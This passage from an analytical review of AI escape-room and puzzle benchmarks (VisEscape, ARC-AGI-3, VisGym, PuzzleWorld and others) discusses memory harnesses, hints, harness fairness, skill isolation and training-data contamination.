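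The paper presents EscapeAgent's modules as an aid to creativity, but longer memory and a tendency to try more things could also explain the improvement. The task list works as a longer memory, and the ablation doesn't include a basic agent that remembers more than ten actions. EscapeAgent was also less likely than the basic agent to operate an item successfully on the first attempt but much more likely to succeed within ten, so some of the improvement comes from persistence.

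### Memory and written reasoning in VisEscape

Lim and colleagues made a similar addition, VisEscaper, to VisEscape. Every ten steps, its memory module has the model update a record of what is on each wall and which objects it has and hasn't inspected. The module also keeps a list of important actions, such as codes the agent has tried. To save space, the record describes views in words instead of storing pictures.

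The reasoning module has the model think in writing before it acts. After acting, the model compares the new view with the previous one and notes the action's effect in under ten words.

The table shows escape rates for some of the models, all from 2024. The last two columns come from a separate test in which agents had both modules and received hints.

| Model | Basic agent | With both modules | With modules and hints | Checkpoints that needed a hint |
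|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 13.3% | 95.0% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 25.0% | 71.7% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 23.3% | 66.7% | 25.1% |
| InternVL2.5 38B | 0% | 0% | 66.7% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0% | 0% | 8.3% | 62.9% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro could already solve parts of the rooms without the modules, completing 18.5% of the checkpoints, more than any other model. With the modules, it completed 42.2%, and the share of rooms it finished rose from 0% to 25%.

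The ablation for VisEscaper measures repeated actions, not escapes. With neither the memory module nor the reasoning module, 29.1% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actions were repeats. The rate was 24.3% with memory alone, 8.5% with reasoning alone and 5.7% with both. Averaged over four models, adding memory cut repetition by 1.6 percentage points without the reasoning module and 9.5 points with it. Lim and colleagues conclude that the two modules work best together. A stored record seems to be of little use unless the model reasons about it before acting.

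But repetition measures success only indirectly. With both modules, InternVL2.5 38B repeated itself less (21.6% compared with 27.5%) but still never escaped.

Lim and colleagues tested reasoning more directly in a separate experiment, where they took one visual quiz from each of the 20 rooms and showed the models the clue and the lock together. GPT-4o solved 9 quizzes when it answered straight away and 13 when it reasoned in writing first, while Claude improved from 6 to 10. Many newer models reason before they answer without any added software, so they would probably gain less from VisEscaper.

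### Hints that give the answer

VisEscape gives the agent a hint after 30 steps without completing a checkpoint. The hint names the next object and what to do with it. If the obstacle is a lock, the hint can include the code, for example 8056. Lim and colleagues used hints so that one impossible checkpoint wouldn't prevent them from studying the rest of the room.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet escaped in 90% of attempts with hints, compared with 21.7% with the modules alone. It needed a hint for about 19% of its checkpoints, and a room has 8.4 checkpoints on average, so that is only one or two hints per room. A room has about that many visual quizzes, so the model may mainly have used hints instead of solving them.

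The hints also changed the ranking by escape rate. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from first to third, and GPT-4o rose from fourth to first. InternVL2.5 38B went from never escaping to the same escape rate as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

An agent could even escape without solving anything itself. If it waited 30 steps for a hint at each of the 8.4 checkpoints and otherwise followed the 27.2-step reference solution, it would need

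8.4 × 30 + 27.2 ≈ 279 steps

which is just under the cap of 300. The escape rate with hints therefore partly measures whether an agent can follow instructions. The share of checkpoints that needed a hint is a better guide to what it solved on its own.

### Keeping the reasoning on ARC-AGI-3

The harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 give no hints about the games. ARC Prize's two versions differ mainly in how much the model can see of its own earlier work, so they are the clearest test of what memory contributes.

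OpenAI looked into this in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. It found two problems with the standard harness:

- *Discarded reasoning*: the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them.
- *Truncation*: when the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. One grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about 42 grids. People need about 50 actions for level 6 of vc33, so a model playing equally well would lose sight of how the level began before finishing it.

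OpenAI changed two settings. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the history. *Compaction* replaces a history that has grown too long with a summary so the model can continue.

Suppose a model playing cd82 works out that the pattern in the corner is its target, but writes in its note only that a key turned the container. Under the standard harness, it would have to work out the target again on the next move. With retained reasoning, it would still have its conclusion, and compaction could carry that into the summary.

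With both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI gives only the combined result, so each setting's contribution is unclear.

OpenAI ran this test on its own model, but ARC Prize later found a large effect too. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter uses both settings. The next table gives GPT-6 Astra's scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run.

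| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 points |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 points |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 points |

The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. The Provider Adapter raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 60 at medium effort, so how much the harness contributes to Astra's score depends on the effort level. More reasoning on each move seems to make up for some of what the standard harness discards. With the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference, although scores this close to 100% leave little room for improvement.

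Because of the squaring in RHAE, the gap in skill may be smaller than the gap in scores. For example, an agent that completes every level with 26% more actions than people scores about 63%. The overall score doesn't show how much Astra lost through extra moves and how much through unfinished levels.

The best time to compact also depends on the model. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a board-game test, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points higher when compaction happened near its context limit instead of at 250,000 tokens. With the same change, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points lower and three other models scored slightly lower.

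### Writing the rules as a program

Schema, a harness by Zeng and colleagues, has the model write down what it learns about a game as a program instead of as notes. The program takes the current observation *o*<sub>t</sub>, an action *a*<sub>t</sub> and an internal record *z*<sub>t</sub> of the situation, and predicts what the model will see next:

(*ô*<sub>t+1</sub>, *z*<sub>t+1</sub>) = *P*(*z*<sub>t</sub>, *o*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>)

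The model works with the program in four ways:

1. *Writing*: it puts its current idea of the rules into code.
2. *Testing*: the harness replays every past move and lists the ones the program gets wrong. In one level of ls20, the program predicted 138 of 139 moves. The exception was a key that turned blue when the program expected it to stay orange. The model added a rule for the object that changes colours, and the program then predicted all 139.
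3. *Planning*: the harness searches for a solution inside the program. For the same level it found one of 15 moves after examining 795 different states.
4. *Acting*: the harness plays the planned moves one at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction.

A search inside the program uses no moves in the real game, so it doesn't lower the score.

Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with each company's own coding software, which lets a model keep files and run code. The results cover only the public games.

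| Model (2026) | Company's coding software | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

The same models scored between 1.2% and 20.2% with ARC Prize's standard harness, so being able to keep files and run code already accounts for a large part of the improvement.

The ablation used Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions. The full harness scored 72.9%. The score fell to 62.3% without the replay test, 59.2% without planning and 58.8% when the model described the rules in prose. It fell furthest, to 52.4%, when the harness no longer stopped at a wrong prediction. In one level, the agent wrongly assumed it could use refuelling stations more than once, played on for 42 moves after the first wrong prediction and ran out of energy. Ten games are too few to rank the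 four parts with confidence, but removing any of them lowered the score by at least ten points.

Zeng and colleagues argue that leading models can already understand unfamiliar environments and just need the right harness. GPT-6 Astra's results partly support this, since it scored almost 100% on the harder semi-private games with no help beyond better memory. Astra also wrote its own compact rules without being told to, which suggests that newer models need less help.

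Schema may still help Astra in much longer games. In MazeBench, a 3D puzzle world with 256 rooms, Astra had collected 30 gems after 20,673 moves using Schema, compared with 23 using OpenAI's coding software. It once reused a rule about sliding on ice it had learned some 25,000 moves earlier. The harness had compacted the history at least 20 times since then, but the rule was still in the program.

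NVIDIA (2026) reports an even higher score on the public games, 100% with all 183 levels completed, using Claude Opus 5 in a harness called AVO. AVO has a lasting memory, coding tools and a supervisor that steps in when the main agent stops making progress. NVIDIA first used it to speed up programs for graphics chips.

NVIDIA describes AVO's result as a rise from a 30% baseline, but 30.2% is Opus 5's score on the semi-private games, so the comparison seems to mix two sets of games. Some of AVO's 70-point gain probably comes from the public games being easier.

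A model may also have seen the public games in training. They came out in March 2026, and Opus 5's training data runs to May. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) warns about this for another public-set result, from a model newer than the games, and concludes that the result shows only that agents can now master the public set. The three models in the Schema table have training data from before the games came out, but Schema's designers could still have adjusted the harness to suit the games.

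ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists results from custom harnesses separately and labels them "Public Demo". One entry, OPINE-World, scored 78.4% with one agent playing while another rewrote and tested a program of the game.

### Which harness is fair?

ARC Prize argues that a standard harness allows models to be compared on equal terms. If each company chose its own software, a higher score could come from better engineering around a weaker model. A plain harness also makes a model's weaknesses easier to see.

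OpenAI replies that its models learn in training to build on their earlier reasoning, and that they keep this reasoning when used in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. Deleting it tests the models under conditions that users rarely encounter. Epoch AI made a similar choice for its board-game test. Outside auditors recommended using one compaction method for all models, but Epoch AI kept each company's own method because people are most likely to use the models that way.

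Identical software can also favour one company. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. (The claim in that headline compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones, so it doesn't show which model is better.)

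François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that he accepts general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he considers this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

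Under Chollet's rule, retained reasoning and compaction are fair, but EscapeAgent and VisEscaper would not be. EscapeAgent's instructions tell the model that it is in an escape game and how to look for uses of a tool. VisEscaper's memory has a place for the objects on each wall, which suits VisEscape's four-walled rooms.

Keeping a model's reasoning between moves also makes the comparison with people fairer. The people who set the ARC-AGI-3 baseline remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage.

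Neither harness is clearly better for comparing models. In December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points with the standard harness, but by 2.5 points with the Provider Adapter. The larger gap may partly reflect how well each model performs without its earlier reasoning. Both models score close to the maximum with the Provider Adapter, so the smaller gap may hide a real difference.

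## Do the benchmarks isolate the skills they name?

The benchmarks mostly don't isolate the skills they name. EscapeBench is presented as a test of creativity, MM-Escape as a test of multimodal reasoning and AgentEscapeBench as a test of reasoning with tools, but an agent needs several other skills to do well on each. To isolate a skill, researchers have to change how much of it a task demands, keep everything else the same and see whether the score changes. In the keypad room from the first section, for example, they could give the agent the code as text to tell whether it had misread the code or forgotten it.

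Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisGym*, built a set of visual puzzles for comparisons of this kind. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PuzzleWorld*, and Tang and Sun (2025), in *Big Escape Benchmark*, did away with the room and gave the model all the clues at once. The next table sets these three beside the earlier benchmarks, using four main labels:

- *Needed*: an agent can't do well without the skill.
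- *Little*: the task hardly calls on the skill, often because the designers kept it out.
- *Varied*: researchers changed the demand for the skill, or the help the agent got with it, and kept the puzzle the same.
- *Scaled*: the demand rises from level to level, but so do other demands.

"Tool use" here means calling software functions with the right inputs. Working out that a belt fits a set of gears counts as reasoning.

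| Benchmark | Perception | Exploration | Memory | Reasoning | Tool use | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeBench | Little | Needed | Varied | Varied | Little | Needed |
| VisEscape | Needed | Needed | Varied | Varied | Little | Needed |
| MM-Escape | Needed | Needed | Scaled | Scaled | Little | Needed |
| EscapeCraft-4D | Varied | Needed | Scaled | Scaled | Little | Needed |
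| AgentEscapeBench | Little | Scaled | Scaled | Scaled | Scaled | Little |
| TextQuests | Little | Needed | Needed | Varied | Little | Needed |
| FlashAdventure | Needed | Needed | Needed | Varied | Little | Needed |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Little | Needed | Varied | Scaled | Little | Little |
| VisGym | Varied | Some tasks | Varied | Varied | Needed | Some tasks |
| PuzzleWorld | Needed | Little | Little | Needed | Little | Needed |
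| Big Escape Benchmark | Some tasks | Little | Little | Needed | Little | Needed |

Agents score lower on larger levels, but these scores don't isolate the skill responsible. A 20-node room in AgentEscapeBench has more to discover, remember and calculate than a 5-node room, so any of these could explain the drop in scores. No benchmark is marked "Varied" in the exploration column, although searching is the main difference between an escape room and an exam question.

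### VisGym changes one thing at a time

VisGym has 17 environments, including mazes, jigsaws, sliding blocks, matchstick puzzles and a simulated robot arm. None is an escape room. The agent acts by calling simple functions, such as one that swaps two pieces. It ends an attempt by calling "stop", and a program then checks the result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models, making 70 attempts at each task and difficulty. The best, Gemini 3 Pro from late 2025, succeeded in 46.6% of attempts at the easy setting and 26.0% at the hard one.

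These averages combine as many skills as an escape rate does. The more useful results come from four comparisons using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models.

In the first test, four puzzles were drawn with typed characters instead of pictures. GPT-5 did much better on most of them, often with three or four times the success rate, so its main difficulty had been interpreting the images. Gemini improved on one puzzle, got worse on another and hardly changed on the other two. The open models did badly with both formats, which suggests that better image recognition alone wouldn't have been enough for them to succeed.

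On the matchstick equation, by contrast, every model did better with the picture than with the typed version. The typed digits were built out of irregular shapes that are hard for models to read. The typed version was supposed to remove perception from the task, but it added a different perceptual problem. Without the other three puzzles, the result would have been easy to misinterpret.

The second comparison varied how much of the episode the agent could see: only the current turn, the last two, the last four or everything. Success generally rose as the agent saw more turns, up to about four, and fell with the full history, though not in every task. GPT-5 made good use of a long history when it had to learn how far a matchstick moved, while Gemini got steadily worse at sliding blocks as its history grew.

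In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, agents did far better when the harness kept their earlier reasoning. The two results may be compatible, because VisGym's history holds old pictures, actions and feedback but not the model's private reasoning. Old pictures may be mostly clutter, while keeping earlier conclusions saves the agent from working them out again.

The researchers then removed the messages that agents received after hitting a wall or making an illegal move. Agents could still see that nothing had changed, but every model's average fell. Informative error messages therefore make a benchmark easier, and they probably raise scores on AgentEscapeBench, which identifies each wrong input. Qian and colleagues built a similar comparison into EscapeBench through its easy, normal and difficult versions.

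Finally, the researchers showed the agent a picture of the finished puzzle at the start, so it didn't have to imagine the solution. Scores generally rose a lot, but in two tasks GPT-5 and Gemini did worse, often stopping while pieces were still visibly out of place. Gemini may have stopped early because it often couldn't tell the starting picture from the finished one. When the researchers showed it 100 pairs of these pictures from each task and asked whether the two looked exactly the same, it wrongly said yes for 80% of the pairs in one of the two tasks where it had done worse and 57% in the other, compared with at most 18% in the three tasks where the picture had helped.

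VisGym also includes a test of exploration, although it concerns training. In one matchstick task, the agent doesn't know how far a given command will move the stick. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on demonstrations with three moves each. In one set, all three moves went roughly towards the target. In the other, the first two were small test moves that revealed the scale, and the third completed the task. The model succeeded 32.9% of the time after training on the first set and 70.0% after training on the set with test moves. Since both sets used the same number of moves per demonstration, the gain came from what the moves revealed.

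ARC Prize reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on the public game tr87 by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had developed on three other games. The model received the grid in the same format both times, so reading it can't have been the obstacle. In bp35, the model scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that perception doesn't limit leading models on the benchmark, but the bp35 result doesn't show why the model failed that game.

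### Successful grabs that the model didn't intend

Wang and colleagues, who built MM-Escape, noticed that some models grabbed the right object while intending something else. They measured this with *intent-outcome consistency*. For each successful grab, a judge compares what the model said it was trying to do with what happened, then scores the grab from 0 for an accident to 1 for a success the model had properly reasoned out.

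| Model (2024) | Intent-outcome consistency, level 3 | Grab success rate, level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.6% | 10.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.7% | 16.2% |

GPT-4o escaped from 71% of these rooms, but its stated intentions mostly didn't match what it picked up. If we treat the consistency score as the share of successful grabs that were deliberate, only about 8% of GPT-4o's grabs both succeeded and matched its stated intention (0.265 × 0.314). For Gemini the figure is about 3%.

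These numbers are only a rough guide. GPT-4o was the judge, so it scored its own runs as well as the other models'. The score is an average that allows partial credit, so 26.5% isn't exactly a share of grabs. A model may also aim correctly but explain itself badly. Even so, the gap is large enough to undermine the idea that a successful grab shows the model recognised the object, and neither the escape rate nor prop gain would reveal the problem.

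### What the model may already know

Designers usually expect a model to have general knowledge, such as that keys open doors. But if the model has already learned the solution to a particular escape room, testing it on that room would be nearly useless.

Wang and colleagues criticise tests based on *Minecraft* because public guides let a model rely on what it has read instead of what it sees. The objection applies at least as well to TextQuests, because walkthroughs of its Infocom games are public. It also applies to EscapeBench, whose rooms come from existing online games with solution guides.

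The scores suggest that models weren't simply repeating memorized walkthroughs. In the tests by Phan and colleagues, GPT-5 got much further with the hint booklets than without them. A model that remembered the full solutions would have finished the games without hints. Partial recall is harder to rule out. A model might remember that the dam in *Zork I* needs a wrench without remembering where the wrench is.

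Researchers could test whether models are remembering *Zork* by renaming its places and objects and redrawing the map, while leaving the puzzles alone. If scores fell sharply, the models had probably been remembering the game. Li and colleagues did check whether leading models had memorised the puzzles in PuzzleWorld, some of which have been public since 2010, and found no evidence of it.

Designers have several ways to keep prior knowledge out, and each leaves a gap.

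| Defence | Examples | What it prevents | What can still help a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tasks | AgentEscapeBench, MM-Escape | Remembering the answer | Learning the program's parts and patterns |
| Private tasks | ARC-AGI-3 | Training on the test itself | Training on similar public tasks |
| Unfamiliar rules | ARC-AGI-3 | Relying on known objects and customs | General habits for exploring abstract games |
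| New material | Big Escape Benchmark, PuzzleWorld | Remembering anything newer than the model's training data | Knowing the conventions of the genre |

Generated tasks are only as varied as the program that makes them. *PuzzleBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 11,840 generated questions about pictures, but only six types of puzzle. Guo and colleagues say that AgentEscapeBench removes familiar domain knowledge. Its chains of tools are certainly new, but the individual tools are less new, since decrypting a message and finding a shortest path are routine for a model trained on code.

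A private test set can stop being a good test even if nobody leaks it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company can ask a model to write more tasks like the public ones, solve them and check the answers with a program, then train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such tasks, the hidden ones differ little from those used in training. ARC Prize therefore made its private games unlike its public ones, and that difference probably protects the benchmark more than secrecy does.

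New puzzles reduce the risk that a model has seen the answers in training, but only while they are new. Big Escape Benchmark draws on television programmes that are still producing episodes, and PuzzleWorld on a monthly puzzle event, so both can add new puzzles. Contamination is a greater risk for benchmarks that don't, such as EnigmaEval, another set of puzzle-hunt questions. Scale AI, which runs EnigmaEval, removed the names of the sources from the puzzles. But Epoch AI notes that Scale tested most models after releasing the benchmark, and that its leaderboard marks those results with warnings about possible contamination.

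*VisualPuzzles* (2025) selects puzzles that need no specialist knowledge, so missing facts are unlikely to be the cause of a wrong answer. This makes wrong answers easier to interpret, although a model may still have seen a puzzle before.

### Puzzles without a room

PuzzleWorld contains 667 puzzles from Puzzled Pint, a monthly event where teams solve puzzles. A puzzle might be a sheet of music whose notes are a code. Nobody tells the solver what to do with it, so working out the question is part of the task. But everything is on the page, so the solver has no drawers to open and no lock on which to test an answer.

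Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, solved 18.0% of the puzzles. Nine people new to puzzle hunts solved 13.9% of the puzzles they tried, and nine occasional players solved 44.4%. Each person tried four puzzles, so the novices' figure is five successes in 36 attempts, which is too small a sample to tell whether Gemini did better or worse. Li and colleagues also list experts at 100%, but they assumed this figure based on how quickly strong teams finish at live events.

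Removing the room didn't make the task easy, so difficulties with reasoning and perception must be enough to make a model fail. But the puzzles still test these two skills together. Li and colleagues looked at 30 puzzles that OpenAI's o3 got wrong and traced 53% of the failures to steps that required spatial reasoning or sketching, such as following a path through a grid. In one puzzle, o3 solved the word clues but lost the layout when it rewrote four interlocking loops as text.

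The model also failed at the first step of most puzzles and rarely recovered from a wrong idea. In the music puzzle, it identified Morse code and stuck with it, although the solution also needed binary and flag signals. An escape room might have exposed the mistake sooner, because a wrong code doesn't open the door.

The number of reasoning steps in a PuzzleWorld solution correlates only weakly (0.24) with the puzzle's difficulty rating. Length was also a poor guide to difficulty for people in VisEscape, but PuzzleWorld has no walking or searching steps to complicate the count.

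Big Escape Benchmark is closer to escape rooms in subject but less like them in what the solver does. Tang and Sun took 252 questions from three television programmes, two about escape rooms and one general quiz. A language model extracted the puzzles and clues from the subtitles. Reviewers then removed puzzles that needed physical interaction and reworded others so that only one answer fitted. Three students answered with a limit of five minutes per question.

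| Questions | People | o4-mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| English, text only | 76.6% | 74.0% |
| English, with pictures | 61.0% | 47.6% |
| Chinese, text only | 62.7% | 29.6% |
| Chinese, with pictures | 46.6% | 10.8% |
| Average | 61.7% | 40.5% |

On average, o4-mini scored far below people, but it nearly matched them on English text questions. It scored 26 points lower on English questions with pictures. People also scored 16 points lower on these, so poor perception may not explain the model's whole drop. The picture questions are different from the text questions and were probably harder in other ways. VisGym avoids this problem by showing the same puzzle in two forms.

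Some benchmarks supply part of a solution to test the rest separately. EnigmaEval includes *meta-puzzles*, which combine the answers to several smaller puzzles. Scale Labs gives the model the correct smaller answers, so a failure must come from combining them. Lim and colleagues similarly showed models a VisEscape clue together with its lock. The same method would suit whole escape rooms. If an agent had every clue from the start, any failure would have a cause other than searching.

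### Does efficiency show that an agent adapts?

ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent by how few actions it takes compared with people. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) argues that such a score can't show whether an agent's reasoning changes when it should. Two agents may finish a level in the same number of actions even if one noticed that its theory was wrong and corrected it, while the other kept trying things until something worked.

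They distinguish two kinds of adaptation. The first is across tasks. An agent that has learned a rule should keep using it when only the puzzle's appearance changes, and change its behaviour when the rule does. In one of the older ARC puzzles, coloured cells drop to the bottom of their columns. A second puzzle adds a grey background but keeps the rule. In a third, connected cells fall as one object, so an agent that still moves them separately has missed the change in the rule.

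The second kind is within a task. Kim and Kim write it as a chain:

Δ*E* → Δ*Z* → Δ*B*

A change in the evidence (*E*) should change the agent's current plan or theory (*Z*), and that should change what it does next (*B*). Their example is r11l, the public ARC-AGI-3 game that all ten testers finished. The player moves an object by means of two connected endpoints, one white and one dark grey. Suppose the agent believes that the white one moves and the grey one is fixed. A researcher could stop the game there and continue it in four copies:

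1. The agent clicks the grey endpoint and the two swap roles. It should give up the idea that the grey one is fixed.
2. It clicks an empty cell and the white endpoint moves there. It should keep its theory.
3. It clicks an obstacle and nothing moves. It should still keep its theory about the endpoints.
4. It gets no new evidence, but has the same number of moves and the same amount of computing as in the other copies.

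An agent that revises its conclusion only in the first copy is responding to evidence. One that revises it in all four is unstable, and one that never revises it is stuck on its first conclusion. Repeating the test would help distinguish these patterns from chance.

The argument for measuring efficiency is that it gives one number for people and machines and penalizes blind search. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that an agent that needs fewer actions has also needed less data and taken fewer risks, which matters where a wrong move can't be undone. The paper describes combining actions, data and risk into a single count as an opinionated choice.

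Kim and Kim's criticism seems to matter most for middling scores. A score of 25% could come from an agent that revised its ideas slowly or from one that searched fairly well. An agent that matches people on games it has never seen can't have done much blind search. But it could still have recognised patterns from similar games in training instead of working out the rules on the spot, and an action count can't distinguish the two.

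Kim and Kim acknowledge problems with the proposed tests. A change that looks superficial may make the task harder, as VisGym's typed matchsticks did. Kim and Kim report no experiments, so it isn't known how current agents would do on these tests.

### Do the scores predict anything else?

Benchmarks that measure the same ability should rank models in roughly the same order. Three models from 2024 have results on the main tests of EscapeBench, VisEscape and MM-Escape, which allows a small comparison.

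| Model | EscapeBench, hints per game | VisEscape, basic agent | VisEscape, with added software | MM-Escape, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.0 (1st) | 6.7% (1st) | 21.7% (2nd) | 39.6% (3rd) |
| GPT-4o | 10.3 (2nd) | 3.3% (2nd) | 13.3% (3rd) | 71.4% (1st) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1 (3rd) | 0% (3rd) | 25.0% (1st) | 46.8% (2nd) |

Each model ranks first in at least one comparison and last in another, but GPT-4o ranks last only when it has the added software. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, though GPT-4o's lead over Claude in MM-Escape is hard to explain that way. Claude solved more on its own in the two benchmarks where it could choose an action without steering, so movement and aim may account for its poor result in MM-Escape.

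GPT-5 is a more extreme case. It made the most unaided progress of the 22 models in TextQuests, but it escaped from only 20% of the 20-node rooms in AgentEscapeBench, partly because it sent calls in the wrong format. Someone choosing a model for a long task would draw opposite conclusions about GPT-5 from the two results.

Wang and colleagues found that models with a higher grab success rate escaped more often from MM-Escape's rooms. This correlation doesn't show that the benchmark isolates the skills it names, because we would expect it whenever leaving a room requires successful grabs. It also doesn't show how well the models would do on tasks outside the room.

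Training offers another way to look for a shared skill. Li and colleagues trained a small model on the written solutions to 80% of the puzzles in PuzzleWorld, then evaluated it on the remaining puzzles and on other tests. On the remaining puzzles, it completed 11.0% of the steps, up from 4.8%, but solved no more puzzles than before.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Picture-and-word puzzles (rebuses) | 3.2% | 5.1% |
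| Questions about pictures | 32.4% | 39.1% |
| Geometry | 65.9% | 66.4% |
| Textbook questions | 63.9% | 60.1% |
| Mathematical word problems | 62.4% | 59.1% |

Li and colleagues describe the skills the small model learned as general and transferable, but their results support a narrower claim. The model improved on some visual tasks and got worse on two others that depend more on outside knowledge. Training one small model also doesn't show that models with high puzzle scores are better at practical work. To test that, researchers would need to run many models on both an escape-room benchmark and a set of real jobs, and show that the escape-room score predicts more than a general test would.
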